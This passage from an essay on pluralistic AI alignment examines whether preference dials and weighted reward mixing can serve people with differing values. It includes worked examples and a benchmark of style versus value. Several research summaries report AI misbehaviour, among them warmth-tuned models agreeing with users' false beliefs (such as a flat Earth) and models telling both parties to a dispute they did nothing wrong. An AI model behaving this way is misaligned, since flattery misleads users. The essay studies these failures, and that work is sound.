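4. So each person gets a model fitted to their own values and not to the average person's.

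Developers of mixing methods say much the same. Shi and colleagues observe that people have different preferences for each objective, and represent these preferences as "a normalized vector". Rame and colleagues hope to limit "the cultural hegemony of a few individuals". Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, want to give users "control over the facets of output text they want to see". Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, complain most bluntly that averaging "picks winners among objectives".

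If the premises hold, dials benefit minorities considerably. In the earlier example, the blunt answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and the guarded one scores 0.5 and 0.8. If six of ten people put 0.8 of their weight on helpfulness and the other four put 0.3 on it, the average helpfulness weight is 0.6. The blunt answer scores higher at that weight, so a model tuned to the average gives it to all ten. By their own weights, the four value the blunt answer at 0.48 and the guarded one at 0.71. With dials, they get the guarded answer and the other six keep the blunt one.

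Whatever the numbers, the best response by a person's own weights scores at least as high, by those weights, as a response somebody else chose. Moving from one shared setting to personal settings therefore makes nobody worse off by their own weights, and it helps everyone whose own weights favor a different answer. Few ways of handling disagreement guarantee this, since a vote or a compromise usually leaves somebody with less than they wanted.

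Dials also have practical merits. Ordinary tuning sets the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness through the mixture of training data and raters' vague overall judgments, where an outsider can't easily find it. A weight of 0.7 is a number that people can see, question and change. Rame and colleagues add that a user whose preferences shift over time needs only a new setting, not a new model. Mixing also requires far less training, since five tuning runs cover all 1,001 weight vectors that five axes allow in steps of 0.1.

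### Do people weigh the same goals?

People surely differ over how much caution they want, but a dial helps only where two goals conflict, and some goals don't. Tsoi and Dönmez tested this by pairing helpfulness with a second quality and training a separate model at each of several weights. Before training, they counted how often the ratings for the two qualities favored different responses from the same pair. In the HelpSteer data, which people rated, helpfulness conflicted with correctness in 2.7 percent of pairs and with coherence in 6.7 percent. Training improved both qualities at every weight, so for these pairings "offering a dial would be a false choice". Helpfulness and brevity conflicted in 77.4 percent of pairs, and the weights did produce a trade-off, with low weights on helpfulness giving concise answers and high weights giving helpful ones.

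A measured conflict between two qualities can also be partly an artifact. In a second dataset, ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4 suggested that helpfulness was broadly compatible with honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Yet after training, every model scored worse than its starting point on the quality paired with helpfulness. Many of the answers had become long and repetitive. When the researchers generated them again with controls on repetition, scores on both qualities rose by 0.10 to 0.15. They couldn't tell whether the answers had improved or the scorer had just penalized repetition. Either way, a developer who took the original scores at face value might have built a dial for a conflict caused largely by repetitive text.

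The premise also assumes that people who weigh a goal differently mean the same thing by it. The two citizens who disagree about assisted dying mean different things by "harm", and no weight on the harm axis can represent that difference.

### Does a weight vector record a person's weighing?

People balance values differently from one question to the next. *EXACT* (2026), which learns a user's preferences from pairs of responses, reports that the same user can have divergent preferences across prompts and topics. A woman might want caution when she asks about her father's heart medication and bluntness when she asks about her own short story. Her helpfulness weight might be 0.2 for the first question and 0.8 for the second. With the scores from the earlier example, a single averaged weight of 0.5 gives her the guarded answer to both. She could keep a separate weight vector for each topic,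 but then someone has to sort her questions into topics, and the system no longer has one record of how she weighs things.

Finding the right weights is also a problem. Rame and colleagues suggest using the user's weights directly, if they are known, or trying several mixtures on sample prompts and keeping the one that scores highest on the user's own reward. Few people know what a harmlessness weight of 0.3 would do to an answer, so a system may have to infer the weights from behavior, and it can infer them wrongly. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who often asks for direct answers. A system that infers preferences from those requests will give direct answers, although hints would better help the student learn.

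The most serious doubt is whether a weighted sum can represent what users value. The guarantee for rewarded soups covers only users whose real preference is such a sum, and Rame and colleagues acknowledge that such sums "cannot encapsulate all types of (human) preferences". Their tests on image captions give some evidence that mixing helps beyond that case, since mixtures of two specialized models also did better on quality measures that no weighted sum of the two training scores could reproduce. That is encouraging for caption quality, but it is little evidence that mixing can serve someone who would never accept a lie in exchange for a more helpful answer.

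Sorensen and colleagues similarly concede that many value pluralists consider values incommensurable and impossible to trade off, and that their trade-off steerable benchmarks, like most of machine learning, are incompatible with that view. A weight vector is therefore a reasonable record of the values of someone who already thinks in exchange rates, but it misrepresents anyone who doesn't.

### Does mixing produce the response that suits the weights?

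Of the three premises, this one has the best support if "suits" means "scores highest". The guarantee for multi-objective decoding depends on conditions that real models meet only approximately, but the method works fairly well in practice. Shi and colleagues found that, with equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, it scored 12.8 percent higher overall than averaging the models' parameters. When the trade-off was between harmlessness and humor, it did worse than models tuned directly on the weighted sum.

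Parameter averaging is less exact. Tsoi and Dönmez trained models at six weights between helpfulness and harmlessness, merged neighboring models to approximate the five weights in between, and compared the results with models trained directly at those weights. In half of the ten comparisons they detected no difference in score. At a helpfulness weight of 0.9, the merged model scored well below the directly trained one on helpfulness. They used one small model and trained each version once, so the size of the gaps could easily change. They conclude that the weight "is not a promise", because its effect depends on the training data and on how the system generates text.

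Shi and colleagues scored the responses with reward models, as did Tsoi and Dönmez, so a high score is weaker evidence than it looks. Their results show that changing the weights changes the scores, but not that a person who holds those weights would recognize the answer as theirs.

Wu and Bodhwani's main test for steerable pluralism is whether steering brings a model closer to what the people in question think, not just whether it changes the model's answers ("Movement Is Not Fidelity"). A researcher who claims fidelity therefore needs independent evidence of those people's views. Suppose 70 percent of a group favors more car-free streets, and the unsteered model supports them 50 percent of the time, which is 20 points off. Told to answer as the group would, the model supports them every time. It has moved a long way in the right direction, but it is now 30 points off. A smaller rise, to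 65 percent, would have been far more faithful. Wu and Bodhwani also require that the improvement survive rewording of the instruction, leave unrelated abilities alone, and not create differences on questions where groups agree.

A similar test for a dial would recruit people with different priorities, show them unlabeled answers generated at several settings, and check whether they preferred the answers from their own setting. Jang and colleagues came closer to this than most. They trained models for opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and friendliness, then had 24 crowdworkers help judge answers for eight simulated users, each with a different combination of the three. In the human evaluation, merged models beat an ordinarily tuned model in 55 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties. A single model trained with the preferences written into its prompt won 62 percent.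 Both results favor personalization, but the crowdworkers were judging how well an answer matched a description they had been given, such as "friendly" or "concise", rather than their own values.

### Is a fitted model a pluralistic one?

Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would be about individual users. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalization as a neighboring field, because predicting what one person prefers doesn't show that a system represents disagreement in a population. Their main classification covers only the 29 of 70 works that name the people whose judgments count as correct, such as a country's residents or an age group. Tsoi and Dönmez's study doesn't qualify, because a weight on helpfulness doesn't identify such a group. One person coded the whole corpus, so borderline works could have been classified differently.

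Ziems and colleagues instead classify personalization as a kind of steerable pluralism in which the supplied perspective is the user's own. That fits the roadmap's definition, which allows any value or perspective to be the one reflected. The classification matters less than the limit of a dial, which might fit all ten people in the earlier example perfectly without showing any of them that the others disagree, or why.

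A model can also fail in the reverse way, by matching the overall population while misrepresenting the groups within it, and this counts in favor of dials. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, one with 80 percent in favor of a proposal and the other with 20 percent. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still gets the overall figure of 50 percent exactly right but misrepresents both groups.

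Ziems and colleagues warn that models personalized to each user could become echo chambers. Rame and colleagues accept that personalization may reinforce people's biases and worsen polarization. They favor personalization within limits, which could be set by mixing only models that developers have trained on diverse and carefully inspected scores.

Steerable pluralism then requires someone to decide which attributes a model may adopt, as Sorensen and colleagues admit. They would consider ruling out hate speech, for instance, and they concede that the selection may be subjective or arbitrary. Attributes that are too broad can also reduce the people they describe to stereotypes. Sorensen and colleagues want models that people can steer toward many attributes "within an acceptable range", but they leave the range to further debate. Tsoi and Dönmez would let the people affected choose the trade-offs.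 In a system of preference dials, the acceptable range is the list of axes and the two ends of each scale. If the system scores only helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, a user who cares most about fairness cannot set a weight for it.

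## Style settings and value positions

Missing axes are one complaint about preference dials. A more basic charge is that the axes already on offer mostly concern style. The argument runs as follows:

1. People who disagree about values want answers with different conclusions, backed by different reasons.
2. Most of the available axes change how an answer sounds and leave its conclusion alone.
3. So turning the dials gives these people the same conclusion in different tones of voice.

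The argument depends mainly on the second step, which is a claim about particular axes that anyone can check.

Some products openly offer style settings. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) reports that since December 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to choose more, less or the default amount of warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* presents the settings as a way to "keep the same capabilities, but adjust the vibe". An emoji setting is clearly not a moral view, so the charge that dials adjust style rather than values matters for systems whose developers say that weights on a few axes serve people with different values.

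### Does the advice change?

A simple way to test whether a dial changes style or values is to ask the same question at two settings and compare what a reader would believe or do after each answer. If the reader would believe and do the same things, the dial is a style setting for that question. If the verdict or advice differs, one answer may be wrong or incomplete, in which case the dial controls quality. But if reasonable people could defend either answer, the dial moves the model between value positions.

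A model's answers vary from run to run, so comparing one answer from each setting proves little. Suppose a model answers a question about assisted dying 20 times at each of two humor settings. If 14 answers support legalization at the low setting and 13 at the high one, the model's position hasn't measurably changed. If the count drops from 14 to 4, the humor dial is also changing the model's position on assisted dying.

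Even a tone setting can slightly change the advice a model gives. OpenAI illustrates its warmth setting with tips for a job interview. The warmer version recommends preparing a few strong stories, practicing out loud and showing curiosity about the team. The cooler version also recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics. These are illustrations rather than recorded outputs, but an applicant who followed only the warmer version might not research the employer.

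The table applies the test to the axes that dial systems commonly offer.

| Axis | What usually changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | The amount of detail | Manner, unless the cuts remove a reason or a warning |
| Complexity | The expertise a reader needs | Manner |
| Humor | Whether the reply jokes, and often its length | Manner on most topics |
| Correctness, coherence | Errors and contradictions | Quality |
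| Harmlessness | What the model will help with, and with what cautions | Verdict |
| Helpfulness | A rater's overall impression | A mixture of all of these |

Correctness and coherence don't express a user's values, because hardly anyone has a reason to want less of them. Questions without an agreed answer are an exception. For example, a scorer that rates the correctness of an essay on whether assisted dying is wrong must either take a side or rate something else, such as the accuracy of the essay's facts.

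Harmlessness is the clearest counterexample to the charge that preference dials change only style. When Lee and colleagues' model refused the question about hunting for fun, the refusal implied that the request was harmful enough to turn away, a moral judgment that a hunter would dispute. The harmlessness dial therefore does change the model's verdict, though only between helping and refusing.

Changing a model's verbosity can affect the substance of its answers, even though verbosity seems the setting most likely to be purely a matter of style. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tuned a small language model with a penalty on long replies. The replies became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. The model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Without the penalty, the same tuning left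 confidence and accuracy at their original levels. Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that the scorer rewards both length and confidence, so a model that can no longer raise its score with longer replies does so with more confident ones.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed collection of responses can reliably tell a successful correction from one that has only moved the problem elsewhere, so developers have to examine what the altered model itself writes. Because their experiment changed the model by training, it doesn't show that a decode-time dial has the same side effect, but it does give anyone testing a verbosity dial a reason to count factual errors as well as words.

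### Four hard cases

A humor dial can be a style setting on one topic and a value position on another. Suppose a user with the dial turned up asks what happens at a Catholic Mass, and the model explains communion accurately but adds a joke about the wafer. The facts are the same as in a solemn answer, but a devout Catholic may think the joke itself is wrong. A joke in instructions for descaling a kettle raises no such issue. A test of whether a dial changes only style therefore has to cover what an answer does as well as what it concludes.

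*Hedging on a moral question.* Words such as "perhaps" indicate how likely a factual claim is to be true, but on a moral question they can change the position itself. Someone who says that abortion is wrong disagrees with someone who says that it may be wrong in some cases. Tuning can change how a model hedges without anyone asking for it. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on two passes through a set of moral dilemmas. On the second pass, its answers moved from exploratory analysis toward categorical pronouncements. For example, an earlier answer about state execution and human dignity says that a person has unconditional worth *because* he is a rational agent, while the later one says that *we must* move beyond sentimentality. A user who sets a confidence dial to "high" may similarly get a ruling instead of reasons that a reader can assess.

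A warm reply can still tell people that they behaved badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, varied tone and verdict separately. Their 804 participants each imagined being the person whom users of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in one of four disputes. Each participant read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum, in either a warm, human-like tone or a neutral, machine-like one. Replies that took participants' side raised their sense of being right by about 2 points on a 7-point scale and made them less willing to apologize or make amends. Tone had no significant effect on either outcome.

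The researchers in that experiment kept tone and verdict separate, but language models often don't. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the model replies in a set of real conversations to be warmer, aiming to keep the content the same, and tuned five models on them. The tuned models' factual error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average across questions about trivia, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories, and 11 points higher when the user's message included a false belief. In one example, a user who felt down suggested that the Earth was flat, and the warm model offered sympathy and agreed. Tuning three of the models toward a cold style instead had effects ranging from a 3-point increase in error rate to a 13-point decrease, so the tuning process alone doesn't explain the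 result.

The closest match to a preference dial is a test in the 2025 preprint of the same study, which involved adding instructions to be warm to the prompt instead of retraining the model. These instructions also raised error rates, though by smaller and less consistent amounts than tuning did. When users stated a false belief, the increase reached 14 points for one of the two models tested. The questions had known answers, so the result doesn't directly measure moral advice, but it suggests that a user who turns up the warmth to get a kinder tone may also get more agreement.

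Asking a model about the same conflict from each side can show whether a warmth setting changes its moral verdicts, even when there is no agreed answer. *Social sycophancy* is a model's excessive affirmation of a user's actions and self-image. One form, described in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), is telling each party to a conflict that they did nothing wrong. For example, a mother who hid a dented car and a neighbor who accused her son could both ask a model who was at fault. If the model clears both of them only when the warmth is turned up, the setting has changed the verdict. The setting has changed only the manner if the model criticizes the same person at every level of warmth, but more gently at higher levels.

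*Bluntness as candor.* Softened criticism can mislead even when every word is true. A reader who thinks a manuscript is unpublishable might tell the novelist that it "has real promise and some areas to develop." If the novelist then sends it to twenty agents, the soft wording has changed the advice she received. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark of social sycophancy, uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of *face*, the value people derive from their self-image. Indirectness protects face by not challenging it. Some people consider that kind and others consider it slightly dishonest, so their disagreement about manner is a disagreement about values.

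### When manner expresses a value

Defenders of dials can generalize from that last case. People hold moral views about how to speak to each other, and a style setting can put those views into effect. A widow may want formal address because she finds familiarity from strangers disrespectful. Someone else may insist on plain language because they think jargon shuts out people without a degree. For these users, a formality or complexity dial directly expresses a value, not just a taste in style.

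*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that pluralism is a property of how people who hold different views handle their disagreement, and that definitions based on the range or proportions of a model's answers leave this out. A model that covers every reasonable opinion across a population could still agree with whoever is talking to it. The paper draws on the philosophers Paul Grice, who studied the rules of cooperative conversation, and Ludwig Wittgenstein. It asks models to do three things: mark the limits of their own perspective (*scoping*), bring conflicts of value into the open (*signalling*), and revise their views on principle rather than under pressure (*repair*).

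The reply refutes the claim that style settings never involve values, but it gives dials limited support. The usual axes, such as humor and verbosity, don't measure scoping, signalling or repair, and are poor proxies for them. The two citizens who disagree about assisted dying also want different conclusions, which a politeness setting can't provide. Setting manner by group rather than by person creates another problem, because norms of address vary within countries. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can reproduce a country's dominant norm while overlooking substantial disagreement within that country.

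### EValueSteer: style against value

When a user has preferences about both style and values, a system has to detect when those preferences conflict and decide which to follow. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether scoring models can do this. Each model received a question, two possible replies and, in most conditions, a description of a user, and had to pick the reply that the user would prefer.

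The value profiles came from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and trust. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use it to place people along two lines. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. The four ends of these lines are the benchmark's value dimensions. Its four style dimensions are verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth, each with a high and a low setting.

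Ghate and colleagues chose 18 value profiles from survey respondents, each with about 200 statements, and combined them with all 16 style profiles to make 288 simulated users. They paired 24 survey statements with questions people had asked chatbots. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote replies leaning toward opposite answers to the survey statement, then rewrote them in contrasting styles. For each user, question and one of four style dimensions, the researchers compared six kinds of pair. Four kinds differed in values, with matching or contrasting styles, and two differed only in style. That gives 288 × 24 × 4 × 6 = 165,888 pairs.

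The six scorers were two dedicated reward models and four general models prompted to act as judges. With the user's full profile, the most accurate scorer was right about 75 percent of the time. With no information about the user, the same scorer was right 42 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. When a scorer saw only the facts relevant to the question, accuracy was above 99 percent.

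That last figure is partly a product of the design, because the researchers kept only questions that GPT-4.1, a strong model, answered perfectly when given the relevant facts. It still shows that the profiles contained the information needed to choose correctly. The scorers did badly at picking out the few relevant statements from a long profile. According to one profile, the user considered God unimportant but valued traditional norms for children. GPT-4.1 Mini picked a faith-affirming reply for that user, but corrected its choice when told to reason step by step first. This prompting raised its accuracy by 5 to 6 points when values were involved and helped one other judge by less. The remaining two judges did not improve.

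The most relevant result comes from tests where style and values conflicted. Scorers chose between a reply that matched the user's values in a style the user disliked and one that matched the preferred style but fitted the user's values less well. Without being told which mattered more, they chose the preferred style more often, by an average of 32.83 percentage points, or roughly 66 choices in 100 to 34. For one of the dedicated reward models, the gap was 46.6 points, or about 73 to 27. The relevant lines may have been hard to find in the long value profile, so the researchers repeated the test with four value statements, at least one of them relevant, and four style statements. The scorers still favored style.

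When given no information about the user, the scorers tended to choose replies that gave little importance to God, national pride and respect for authority. They leaned more moderately toward self-expression, and they differed on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted. Of the roughly 94,000 survey respondents the researchers classified, the largest group, 41 percent, held traditional and survival values, the outlook furthest from the scorers' default leaning. Most scorers also favored long, formal and hard-to-read replies, although Gemini 2.5 Flash favored concise ones.

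The 33-point gap is best treated as a rough figure. Three annotators checked 200 of the replies and found 98.6 percent acceptable on average, but the style contrasts were stronger than the value contrasts. The style rewrites were meant to differ as much as possible, and the verbose replies averaged 218 words against 49 for the concise ones. The value contrasts were implicit, and the reply labeled as misaligned was sometimes only more neutral, as on abortion. The annotators agreed with each other about style 98.8 percent of the time and about values 84.4 percent of the time. Some of the bias toward style may therefore arise because the style differences were easier to notice, and a person reading the same pairs might also notice the length first.

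The benchmark also classes confidence as style, so a scorer that prefers a firm opinion on abortion to a tentative one counts as following a stylistic preference, though the case of hedging suggests that this preference is partly about values. The researchers acknowledge that the survey omits many outlooks, including Indigenous worldviews. The scorers date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages do not describe the much stronger models released since.

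### Other evidence of style bias

Studies with human judgments support the general pattern. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected cases from a large set of real user votes in which people chose the response with the less elaborate style. Five reward models agreed with the people in only 20 to 51 percent of these cases. Because the researchers selected cases where style and human choice conflicted, the figures don't measure accuracy on ordinary pairs, but they show that the bias extends beyond synthetic text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists related biases in models that predict preferences, including favoring bullet points where prose would suit better and broad statements that don't address the specific question.

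Reward models can be biased for or against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, with some of the correct solutions padded from about 170 words to nearly 480. An older model rewarded the padding, but several newer ones penalized it, apparently because their developers had tried to remove the earlier bias. The penalty was sometimes large enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five models favored confident answers. Their accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average when correct answers began by admitting some doubt, and they preferred confident wrong answers to wrong answers that expressed doubt.

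Developers can reduce some of these biases without retraining. Liu and colleagues find the direction in a scorer's internal representation that tracks an attribute such as length, then adjust the final scoring step to depend less on that direction. Combining several such edits raised agreement with people on the style-conflict cases by an average of 18 points. Fein and colleagues had similar success with length and expressed uncertainty, but found that a scorer's tendency to reward agreement with the user, which affects the verdict rather than the manner, was harder to correct this way.

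The value leanings of reward models seem to start before preference training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement and freedom relatively high, while those built on Google's Gemma did the same for words about love and relationships. Two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same human judgments, differed in their top answer, with one choosing "Freedom" and the other "Love". Christian and colleagues found the same split in the underlying language models before any preference training, and it persisted when they trained new reward models on identical data.

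A scorer's values depend partly on which language model its developers started from, as well as on whose judgments they collected. This makes the secular lean that Ghate and colleagues measured harder to interpret, and it means an axis labeled "helpfulness" can favor one set of values over another.

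## Disagreements that no setting of the weights can express

Even if developers removed every bias from their scorers, some people would find no setting that suits them, because a weighted sum of scores can reproduce only certain combinations of choices. Small worked examples show which combinations it cannot reproduce. All the scores in them are made up, on scales from 0 to 1 unless stated otherwise.

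### One weight vector for every choice

Take a list of choices that one person makes. In the $k$th choice, the person prefers response $c_k$ to its rival $d_k$ as an answer to prompt $x_k$. The choices are representable if a single weight vector makes every chosen response outscore its rival:

$$w_1\big[R_1(x_k,c_k)-R_1(x_k,d_k)\big]+\dots+w_M\big[R_M(x_k,c_k)-R_M(x_k,d_k)\big]>0\quad\text{for every }k.$$

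It is usually easy to find weights that fit one choice, but the same weights have to fit every choice on a person's list. Two people have a *representable disagreement* if each person's list passes this test, with a separate weight vector for each person. The earlier disagreement over the blunt and guarded answers is representable, since each side has a dial setting that gives it the answer it wants.

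A quick way to spot an impossible list is to add up the scores. If the chosen responses together score no higher on any axis than the rejected responses together, no weights can give the chosen responses the larger weighted total. Conversely, if no weights fit the list, some of the choices will add up this way, as long as a choice may count more than once.

A few axes can produce only a small share of the possible patterns of answers. With two axes, the answer to each choice changes at most once along the dial, so ten two-way choices produce at most eleven of the 1,024 possible patterns. In general, $M$ axes and $N$ two-way choices give at most $\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\binom{N}{i}$ of the $2^N$ possible patterns.

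| Axes | Patterns available for 10 choices (of 1,024) | Patterns available for 20 choices (of 1,048,576) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 21 |
| 3 | 56 | 211 |
| 5 | 386 | 6,196 |

With five axes and twenty choices, the dials can express at most about 0.6 percent of the possible combinations of choices. They could still represent a much larger share of people, because people's choices cluster. Someone who wants caution about medicines probably wants it about power tools too. The count only shows how much the method relies on that clustering.

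### A position that no axis measures

One reply argues that the law should let doctors help dying adults to die, and another argues that it shouldn't. Both are clear, polite and equally long, and both score 0.8 on helpfulness, 0.9 on harmlessness and 0.1 on humor. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each reply totals 0.69. Any other weights would also give equal totals, because the replies have the same score on every axis.

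When two replies tie on every objective, the system still favors whichever one the reference model favors. Multi-objective decoding uses the scores only to raise or lower the reference model's probabilities, so equal scores leave the balance between the two replies unchanged. If the reference model writes the permissive reply seven times in ten, the steered model does too, wherever the user sets the dials. The steered model would keep the value leanings that Christian and colleagues traced back to pretraining.

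A near tie can be worse than an exact one. If the harmlessness scorer gives 0.91 to the reply against legalization and 0.90 to the one in favor, turning up harmlessness can only push the model toward the first. A supporter of legalization who turned it up because she worries a great deal about harm would push the model toward her opponents' conclusion.

Defenders of dials can answer that a user could type the position she wants the model to argue. This works, but the instruction then steers the reply and the weights contribute nothing. Developers could also add an axis for support of assisted dying, which would separate replies for and against it but would not help with the next dispute, over abortion or animal testing. Or they could have the model present both positions at every setting. That may well be the best policy for a contested law, though it would not fit the answer to the user's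 values.

### One word for two harms

Suppose a devout hospice nurse thinks that mocking what people hold sacred does real harm, and that keeping dose information from someone in pain is cruel. She sends two requests to a model that scores each response as (helpfulness, harmlessness). For a religious satire, writing it scores (0.9, 0.8) and declining scores (0.3, 0.9). For a question about painkiller doses, full information scores (0.9, 0.5) and a hedged answer scores (0.4, 0.9).

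She wants the model to decline the satire. With harmlessness weight $h$, that requires $0.1h > 0.6(1-h)$, so $h$ must exceed 0.857. She also wants the full dose information, which requires $0.5(1-h) > 0.4h$, so $h$ must be below 0.556.

| Harmlessness weight | Satire | Painkiller question |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.556 | Model writes it | Full information |
| 0.556 to 0.857 | Model writes it | Hedged answer |
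| Above 0.857 | Model declines | Hedged answer |

Her combination isn't in the table, and the totals confirm this. The responses she prefers total 1.2 for helpfulness and 1.4 for harmlessness, less than the 1.3 and 1.7 for the responses she rejects.

Stretching parts of the scale would not let the weights express her preferences. Her preferred responses include one 0.9 for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and so do the rejected ones, so these scores cancel. The remaining scores are 0.3 and 0.5 for her preferred responses and 0.4 and 0.8 for the rejected ones. Any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher will still favor the rejected responses.

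The nurse needs a scorer that reflects her idea of harm. If the satire scored 0.2 for harmlessness instead of 0.8, any harmlessness weight between 0.462 and 0.556 would give her both answers she wants. Her disagreement is therefore about what counts as harm, not how much harmlessness should count. To serve both her and a neighbor who enjoys the satire, the developer needs two scorers, and adjusting the weights can't provide the second.

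### A priority that never gives way

Suppose a user's rule is never to deceive, whatever the gain, and the system scores honesty and helpfulness with weights that sum to 1. If a deception lowers the honesty score by 0.1 and could raise helpfulness by as much as 1, the honesty weight has to exceed $1/1.1$, or 0.909, to rule it out. The weight has to exceed 0.990 if the deception lowers honesty by 0.01, and 0.999 if it lowers honesty by 0.001. Because the drop in honesty can be arbitrarily small, no weight below 1 rules out every deception.

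A weight of exactly 1 on honesty rules out every deception, but it gives helpfulness no weight. A full explanation of a tax form and the reply "I don't know much about tax" could both be honest, so they would score the same even though the user wants the explanation.

Her preference is *lexicographic*, meaning that it ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. She compares honesty first and looks at helpfulness only if honesty is equal. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, recalls a result about such preferences that the economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954. When the quantities vary continuously, no formula that gives each option a single number can reproduce these preferences, whether or not the formula is a weighted sum.

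No single numerical score can rank replies by honesty first and helpfulness second if honesty can take any value between 0 and 1. At each level of honesty, the most helpful reply must score higher than the least helpful one, so each level takes up an interval on the number line. These intervals can't overlap, because every reply at a higher level must score above every reply at a lower one. Each interval therefore contains a fraction that no other interval contains. But there are more levels of honesty between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the intervals can't all fit. An ordered list of two criteria, honesty and then helpfulness, can express this ranking.

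In practice, scores often come in steps, so a large enough weight can give one attribute strict priority. On HelpSteer's whole-number ratings from 0 to 4, one step of correctness outweighs any possible gain on the other attributes once correctness has more than 0.8 of the total weight. That is a good reply to Debreu's theorem, but it doesn't extend well to reward models, whose scores are continuous and noisy. Suppose the tax explanation scores 0.911 for honesty and 0.9 for helpfulness, the evasive reply scores 0.913 and 0.4, and the gap in honesty is just noise. With an honesty weight of 0.999, the evasive reply wins by 0.9125 to 0.9110.

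Risk raises a further difficulty. Expected utility theory includes a *continuity* axiom: if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that someone who rejects continuity but keeps the other axioms acts as if comparing lists of numbers, where each later number matters only if the earlier ones tie. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to sequential decisions and adds an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of a critically unsafe outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative.

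Under a weighted sum, some chance of deception is always acceptable. If a useful honest reply is worth 0.9, a poor honest reply 0.4 and a deception −10, then trying for the useful reply scores better than settling for the poor one as long as the chance of deceiving is below 4.6 percent. But giving honesty strict priority looks extreme here too, because every substantial answer has some chance of misleading someone, so helpfulness would hardly ever matter. Most people who say they never deceive probably mean that they won't do it on purpose, and an honesty score doesn't measure intent.

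### The reply in the middle

A man has to write to his elderly father that the cancer has returned. A model drafts three letters and scores each for candor and comfort. A stark letter scores (1, 0), a soothing one that avoids the subject scores (0, 1), and the one the man wants, which is fairly candid and fairly comforting, scores (0.45, 0.45).

No weights rank the third letter first, because its total is always 0.45 and at every setting one of the others totals at least 0.5. Choosing it still isn't a mistake, since neither of the others beats it on both axes. It belongs to the *Pareto front*, the set of options that no rival beats on one axis without doing worse on another.

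Geometry explains the result. If the letters are points on a chart, the weights set the tilt of a straight ruler, and choosing the highest weighted total means sliding the ruler outward until it touches its last point. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a ruler reaches only the parts of the front that bulge outward. Where the front curves inward, the ruler rests on the ends and never touches the middle. If the whole front curves inward, only its two endpoints can be chosen, as *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes, adding that most decoding-time methods share this limitation. Better decoding wouldn't help, because it would find the highest weighted total more reliably, and the third letter doesn't have the highest total. *ParetoHqD* says only that such fronts may arise when developers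 align language models, so it is unclear how often users would run into one.

One reply to this example is that a coin toss between the stark letter and the soothing letter has an average score of (0.5, 0.5), which beats the third letter on both axes. Researchers usually state the goal as an average. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026), for instance, maximizes the expected weighted score, with the usual drift penalty. An average over many conversations can be a sensible goal for a company, but the father will read only one letter, either the stark one or the soothing one.

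Another reply is that models with a drift penalty give every response some probability. With equal weights, a penalty strength of 0.1 and a reference model that gives all three letters the same probability, the man would get the balanced letter 23 percent of the time and each of the others 38 percent. If the reference model were more than 1.65 times as likely to produce the balanced letter as either rival, the balanced letter would become the most likely, but because of the reference model rather than his weights.

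The most serious reply is that the failure comes from the scorer's units. If the developer took the square root of every score, the balanced letter would score 0.67 on both axes and win at any candor weight between 0.33 and 0.67. The reply holds unless a score of 0.45 really is worth less than half as much to the man as a score of 1. No such rescaling solves the nurse's problem.

### The same values in a different situation

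A mother whose son dented a neighbor's car might ask a model what to say. Suppose advice to tell the neighbor scores 0.1 on loyalty and 0.9 on honesty, while advice to keep quiet scores 0.9 and 0.2. If the two weights sum to 1, telling the neighbor gets the higher total only when the honesty weight is above 0.533. She wants to tell the neighbor when another boy is about to take the blame and to keep quiet when the dent is tiny, so her honesty weight would have to be both above and below 0.533.

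Berlin and Williams would see no inconsistency here, but a fixed weight can't change with the circumstances. The obvious defense is that the scores should change instead. A scorer reads the prompt as well as the response, so it could lower silence's honesty score to 0.05 when an innocent boy will take the blame. An honesty weight of 0.5 would then produce the right advice in both cases.

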